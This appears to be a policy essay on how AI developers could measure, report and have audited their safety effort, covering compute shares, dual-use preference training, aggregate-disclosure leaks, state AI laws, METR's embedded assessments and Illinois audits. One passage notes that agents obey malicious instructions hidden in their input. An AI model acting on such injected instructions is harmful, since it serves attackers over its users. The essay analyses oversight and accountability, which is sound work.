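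Dean and Larsen instead want companies to publish how much compute goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more powerful. In their two sample disclosures, this research uses 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. A company under a limit on capabilities research would want to report a low figure, as with emissions, so the familiar checks for missing items would suit this measure better. But the company would still gain by reclassifying capabilities research as safety work. Preference training would be as hard to classify as before, and Dean and Larsen devote a whole supplement to separating capabilities research from other research.

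### Spending more need not make anyone safer

Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, but a million dollars of safety work might prevent a disaster or achieve nothing, and the reported figure would be the same either way.

Even useful spending tends to bring smaller gains as it grows. In Tsoy's model, a company's cost per unit of output is *a + b/n^β*, where *n* is the effective number of examples used for safety training, *a* is the cost that would remain after perfect training, *b* sets how much accidents add to costs, and *β* sets how quickly more training reduces that added cost. If *b* is 100 and *β* is 0.5, accidents add 10 to the cost of each unit with 100 examples, 5 with 400, and 2.5 with 1,600. The first 300 extra examples save twice as much as the next 1,200, even though the model assumes that every example costs the same.

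The effect of training also depends on who does it. Tsoy assumes that a travel agency's own data suits its chatbot better than the developer's general data does, and models this by raising the developer's number of examples (plus one) to a power. If that power were 0.5, the developer would need 9,999 examples to match the agency's 100. A ranking by spending would put the developer far ahead despite the equal result. Tsoy's formula is meant for everyday errors such as toxic or unqualified answers, so it can't show how spending affects the risk of a catastrophe, where the relationship could be much less smooth.

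In Gan's model, which does deal with catastrophe, the source of the extra compute also matters. A lab can take it from customers or from capability research, and either choice increases safety directly by the same amount. Taking it from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but leaves the world exposed for longer at each capability level. The invented developer's share would barely show the difference. If it spent an extra $50 million on safety, its share would rise from 11.1% to 15.8% if the money came from outside the research budget, and to 16.7% if it came from other model research.

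A spending figure can also make a more efficient developer look worse. If the interpretability team found a way to do the same work for $30 million and the developer kept the savings, its share would fall from 11.1% to 8.0%.

The obvious alternative is to measure results, but the available measures are not very dependable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, notes that several of the most-cited benchmarks in its field needed substantial correction after independent checks. The review takes these corrections as a sign that the field is maturing, which seems fair, but a company's published score could still change considerably when someone audits the benchmark.

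Readers can also use spending figures, but not results, to judge whether a developer is spending as much on safety as it promised or as much as it should. Tsoy finds that a developer may invest too little because its customers don't pay it for the full benefit. For example, an extra $10 million of safety training might save customers $15 million but let the developer raise its fees by only $8 million. The developer would lose $2 million, so it wouldn't do the training, although the industry as a whole would be $5 million better off. In such a case, low spending would be a warning sign, though not proof that the models were unsafe.

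Governments would worry if a country's R&D spending halved, but they don't assume that a country which spends twice as much makes twice as many discoveries. Measures of safety effort should be read the same way. A regulator that wants to require a particular level of safety will also need a measure of results. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

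### Safety work that makes models more capable

Preference training is hard to classify because it improves both safety and capabilities, and even an honest statement of purpose cannot separate the two. Counting it as safety work could do worse than inflate the reported percentage. Such work is the exception to Gan's case for committing early, because a developer that used it to meet a minimum share could bring dangerous capabilities closer while complying with a rule meant to reduce the danger.

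Safety work can also help people who want to misuse a model. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for making an AI system follow human intentions can also make it more useful to malicious users, because it does what they want more reliably. It recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether their methods make misuse more likely. On dangerous-capability tests, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system, rather than just testing for them, could be sensitive to share. The invented developer's $40 million might pay for both kinds of work.

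*Beyond the Leaderboard* provides some evidence that improvements in safety and capability are only partly correlated. An agent's skill at using software tools is a poor predictor of whether it will act on unwarranted assumptions when its instructions are unclear, or obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it is given. Training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than their general improvement would predict.

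This evidence is a good reply to the view that safety is just a by-product of better models, in which case a separate figure for safety effort would be pointless. It is a weaker reply to the worry about dual use, because it shows only that more capable agents don't automatically become safer, not that safety training leaves their capabilities unchanged. It also concerns agents that use tools, and preference training may behave differently.

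Tsoy comes close to denying that safety work can be distinguished from work that makes a model more useful. Tsoy models preference training as a safety investment and assumes that more of it never makes an AI model less useful, because the training is meant to find the best balance between safety and usefulness. On that view, 33.3% is a reasonable figure. A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that the developer would have paid for the training anyway to please its customers.

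A standard could avoid settling this disagreement by giving work with two purposes its own line. The OECD wants a single primary objective in international reports but accepts that countries may record several objectives for a research programme in their own systems. If the tests count as research, the invented developer would then report 11.1% for work done only for safety, 22.2% for mixed work and 66.7% for everything else. Readers who consider preference training a safety measure could add the first two figures, and sceptics could use only the first.

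Developers would be tempted to move ordinary research into the mixed category. If this developer reclassified $100 million of work on following instructions, its mixed share would rise to 33.3%, but the narrow figure would stay at 11.1%. To raise the narrow figure, it would have to claim that the work had no commercial use, which is much harder to say about something it sells.

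## Getting AI developers to report, and checking what they say

Even a good definition of safety effort is useful only if several developers follow it. The older standards spread mainly because governments made companies answer R&D surveys, investors and customers asked for emissions figures, and securities law made listed companies report cyberattacks. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most advanced AI models, however, have their most direct safety reporting duties as of December 2026 under new laws written specifically for them.

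### Where the old routes lead

The cheapest option would be to add a question about safety to an R&D survey that a government already sends out. In Great Britain, companies would have to answer it by law. But these surveys depend on keeping answers confidential, and when so few companies take part, it is hard to publish useful results without revealing what individual companies said.

Investors probably have less influence over AI safety reporting than they had over emissions reporting. Anthropic's founders will hold a majority of the votes on most matters after it sells shares, so other shareholders can ask for a safety figure but can't insist on one. Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders have many other businesses to ask about. But companies answered CDP's questionnaires partly because they didn't want to fall behind competitors, and that pressure could be stronger in an industry small enough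 for a journalist to name every developer that refused.

Securities law applies to more of the industry now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares. But a safety budget is rarely material to investors, and the SEC is trying to reduce what companies have to disclose.

### What the AI laws ask for

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. DLA Piper (2026) thinks they arguably amount to an emerging national standard while there is no federal one. Their main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

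California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the developers it covers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious incidents and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit, which Cooley (2026) identifies as the main difference from the other two.

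The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary, but following it is one way for a developer of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it and Meta has not. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, while the public gets at most a summary. Signatories may redact that report only if national security law requires it.

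| | Applies from | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside checks | Figure for safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None required | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None required | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| EU code | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | No |

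The legislatures of California and New York both found that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent enough, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" information. But each developer writes its own framework, so the two states' laws mostly standardise the topics that frameworks cover.

The EU code comes closest to covering safety effort. Signatories promise to give the people responsible for managing risk appropriate staff, money and computing power. Signatories' reports to the AI Office also describe the resources that model evaluators received. The code doesn't define or require a total for any of these resources.

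The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer doesn't have to publish a safety share, but it could face a fine for making one up. But the laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so without an agreed definition, a developer that chose the most flattering way of counting would have a decent defence.

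New York might be able to require a spending figure without passing another law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. The act also lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are things like information about what happened after an incident, so developers might argue that the office has no power to require spending figures. Still, a large frontier developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office, which gives the office leverage that the OECD and the ISSB have never had.

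### A total that reveals one company's number

Britain's R&D survey covers around 20,000 businesses, so a published total reveals almost nothing about any one of them. But the chairs who led the drafting of the EU code assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Suppose instead that a government surveys three AI developers in confidence and publishes only their combined safety spending, $1,400 million. Each developer can subtract its own spending from the total.

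| Developer | Its own spending ($m) | What it learns the other two spend together ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 500 |
| B | 400 | 1,000 |
| C | 100 | 1,300 |

B competes with C for staff and knows that C's safety team is small, so it guesses that C spends between $50 million and $150 million. A must then spend between $850 million and $950 million, which lets B estimate its largest competitor's budget to within 6%. If A has already published its own figure, B can subtract that too and learn that C spends exactly $100 million.

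The public learns much less. Suppose that next year A raises its spending to $1,200 million, B's stays the same and C's falls to $20 million. The total rises by 16% to $1,620 million, which looks like good news, although C has cut its safety spending by four-fifths. The secrecy was meant to protect A and C from competitors, but those competitors would learn from the survey, while the cut would be hidden from everyone else. Statistical offices usually withhold a total like this, and then the public would learn nothing.

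Incident reports may have the same problem. From 2027, California must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about serious AI incidents. There are so few developers that readers may be able to guess which one an incident involved.

### Ranges, delays and private reports

The government could publish a range instead of a total. If it announced only that the three developers spent between $1 billion and $2 billion, B could work out only that A's budget was between $450 million and $1.55 billion. That protects A quite well, but the range would be the same the following year, so readers wouldn't notice any change in spending.

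Each developer could also publish its safety share under its own name as a range, such as 5–10% or 10–20%, so that readers could compare companies. But a developer at 9.8% would have a reason to relabel a little other work as safety and move into the higher range. Chinese firms just below the R&D thresholds for a tax cut did similar relabeling.

Delaying publication helps because old figures reveal less about a company's current plans, but they are also less useful for holding anyone to a promise. If OpenAI had published, after a two-year delay, the compute its Superalignment team used in the year to July 2024, the figure would have come out in July 2026, more than two years after the company dissolved the team.

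Reporting only to a regulator avoids the subtraction problem, since the regulator can compare A with C directly and publish nothing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, would have developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research. The reports would include the share of compute that AI uses to work autonomously in each of four categories. The government would publish combined results once a year. ARI also wants public summaries for the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight, because it considers that information less commercially sensitive.

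ARI's proposal measures automation, not safety effort, but it would require somebody to decide which work counts as safety work. Its weakness is that outsiders would depend on the regulator to notice a problem and act on it. In 2025, the chairs of the EU code considered the AI Office badly understaffed and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

The best compromise is probably for developers to publish their safety shares under their own names and give the dollar amounts and chip-hours only to a regulator. Anthropic has already voluntarily published a share for one week. A competitor that could estimate Anthropic's total research compute could work out roughly how much went to safety, but it's hard to see what advantage that would give the competitor.

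### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access much like that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of its compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

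OpenAI followed in November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In an early case, this kind of access let METR give a more precise figure than the developer had published. Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was true, but readers of the public version couldn't have known how close the estimate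 was to two.

Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence.

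Assurance needs stable criteria, traceable records and checkers who are competent and independent. The embedded assessors are strongest on records and competence. They are weakest on criteria, because no developer has an agreed definition of safety effort for them to apply. Two assessors looking at the same budget today could therefore reasonably report different totals. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made the related point that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access.

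METR's independence is disputed. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the rules accountants follow.

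The objection about social ties is fair, but METR's comment on the factor of 1.97 is some evidence that METR will contradict its host in public. The objection about access is more serious, because a developer is most likely to end an arrangement when the assessors find something damaging, which is when the public needs them most.

### The Illinois audits

From 2028, developers in Illinois will find it harder to avoid checks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the only state to require an independent audit of large frontier developers. The details here come from the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed.

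The auditor must have experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can stop it from copying them or taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

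| | METR at Anthropic | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None agreed for safety effort | The law and the developer's own framework |
| Records | Access much like an employee's | Everything the auditor reasonably needs |
| Who chooses the checker | The developer | The developer |
| Can the developer stop the checks? | Yes, according to Gyges | No, the law requires them every year |
| What the public sees | Main conclusions, with much of the evidence redacted | A summary and a redacted report |

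The criteria are again the weak point. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the framework that the developer wrote. If a framework promised 20% of the company's compute to safety research, the auditor could not judge whether the company had kept its promise without knowing the period and the total the 20% is measured against, both of which OpenAI left unclear in 2023. But a developer could avoid the question by promising only "substantial" resources, so the audits could discourage the specific promises that are most useful to outsiders.

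Finding auditors may also be difficult. ARI sees no healthy market for independent verification of AI developers, and wants government staff to do all the examinations at first. If private firms take on some of the work later, developers would pay them through a fund that the regulator runs. Two firms would examine each developer in each area of risk, and the government would eventually choose one of the two. ARI would also limit how much of a firm's revenue can come from one developer.

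That limit would be awkward in such a small industry. A specialist firm whose only clients were five developers would have to get at least 20% of its revenue from one of them. Large accountancy firms have plenty of other clients, but fewer people who understand AI models.

### Adding up a budget and judging whether it works

Accountants could check a spending figure without much knowledge of AI once somebody had settled the categories. Suppose the hypothetical developer reports $100 million for work done only for safety. An accountant randomly samples projects from this category that cost $10 million in total, reads the project plans, staff records and chip logs, and finds that $1 million of the work was for an ordinary product. If the sample is typical, about $10 million of the $100 million is in the wrong category. An accountant who tolerated a 5% error would accept at most $5 million,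 so the developer would have to correct the figure.

The accountant doesn't need to judge whether the research was good. That takes people who can test the models and try to get around their safeguards, and even they may disagree.

ARI similarly distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its published framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms could eventually help check compliance, but ARI would always leave judging the framework to the government, because that judgment affects what the next set of rules should require.

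A developer can follow its procedures perfectly and still be unsafe. Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on Japan's nuclear industry, which had formal procedures for managing risk before the Fukushima disaster but tended to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". They want AI developers to document how they deal with safety problems throughout development, and independent auditors to check the documents. An audited safety budget would be even weaker evidence of safety than an audited procedure, so it should not carry a label suggesting that the models are safe.

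The two jobs need different people, and a developer could hire both. An accountancy firm could check the figures for staff, money and compute each year, while specialists such as METR test the models and safeguards. METR could help the accountants decide whether a particular experiment belongs in the safety category, but adding up payrolls would waste its staff's time.

### Can a standard keep up?

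The older standards developed slowly. The SEC adopted a rule on cyberattacks twelve years after it first issued guidance. Britain began requiring emissions reports about 15 years after the Greenhouse Gas Protocol partnership began, and statisticians still argue about software sixty years after the first Frascati Manual. But AI developers can change their methods in months. A list of safety techniques from 2023 might well have left out the automated monitoring of AI agents, which was using a good deal of OpenAI's compute by August 2026.

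Numbers written into law can become outdated too. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the chairs of the EU code, only a handful of models were above that level when the AI Act passed, but there could be hundreds within a few years.

The best reply is that definitions can stay fixed while guidance on examples changes. The Frascati definition has barely changed since 1963, and the OECD dealt with machine learning by publishing guidance instead of a new edition. Similarly, SEC staff issued a statement in 2024 that had no legal force but quickly changed which item companies used to report cyberattacks.

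People writing rules for AI are already including ways to update them. The chairs of the EU code recommended regular updates, perhaps every two years, with continuous guidance in between and emergency changes in rare cases. California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the state law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still make sense. ARI would put broad categories of research in the law and leave subcategories and measurement rules to a regulator.

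This answers most of the objection, but guidance can change a figure as much as a new definition can. If a regulator decided that preference training counted as safety work, the hypothetical developer's share would triple, even though neither its work nor the wording of the definition had changed. Developers would need to recalculate earlier years' figures whenever the guidance changed, or publish the old and new figures together for a while. They would also have a strong incentive to influence whoever wrote the guidance.

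The units may be harder to keep up to date than the examples. Suppose AI agents take over half the work of a developer's 80 full-time safety researchers and engineers, and the developer moves 40 of them to other projects. Its safety staff falls by half while the amount of safety work stays the same. A staff count alone would suggest that the developer cared less about safety, but readers who could also see how much compute the agents used would have a good idea of what had happened.
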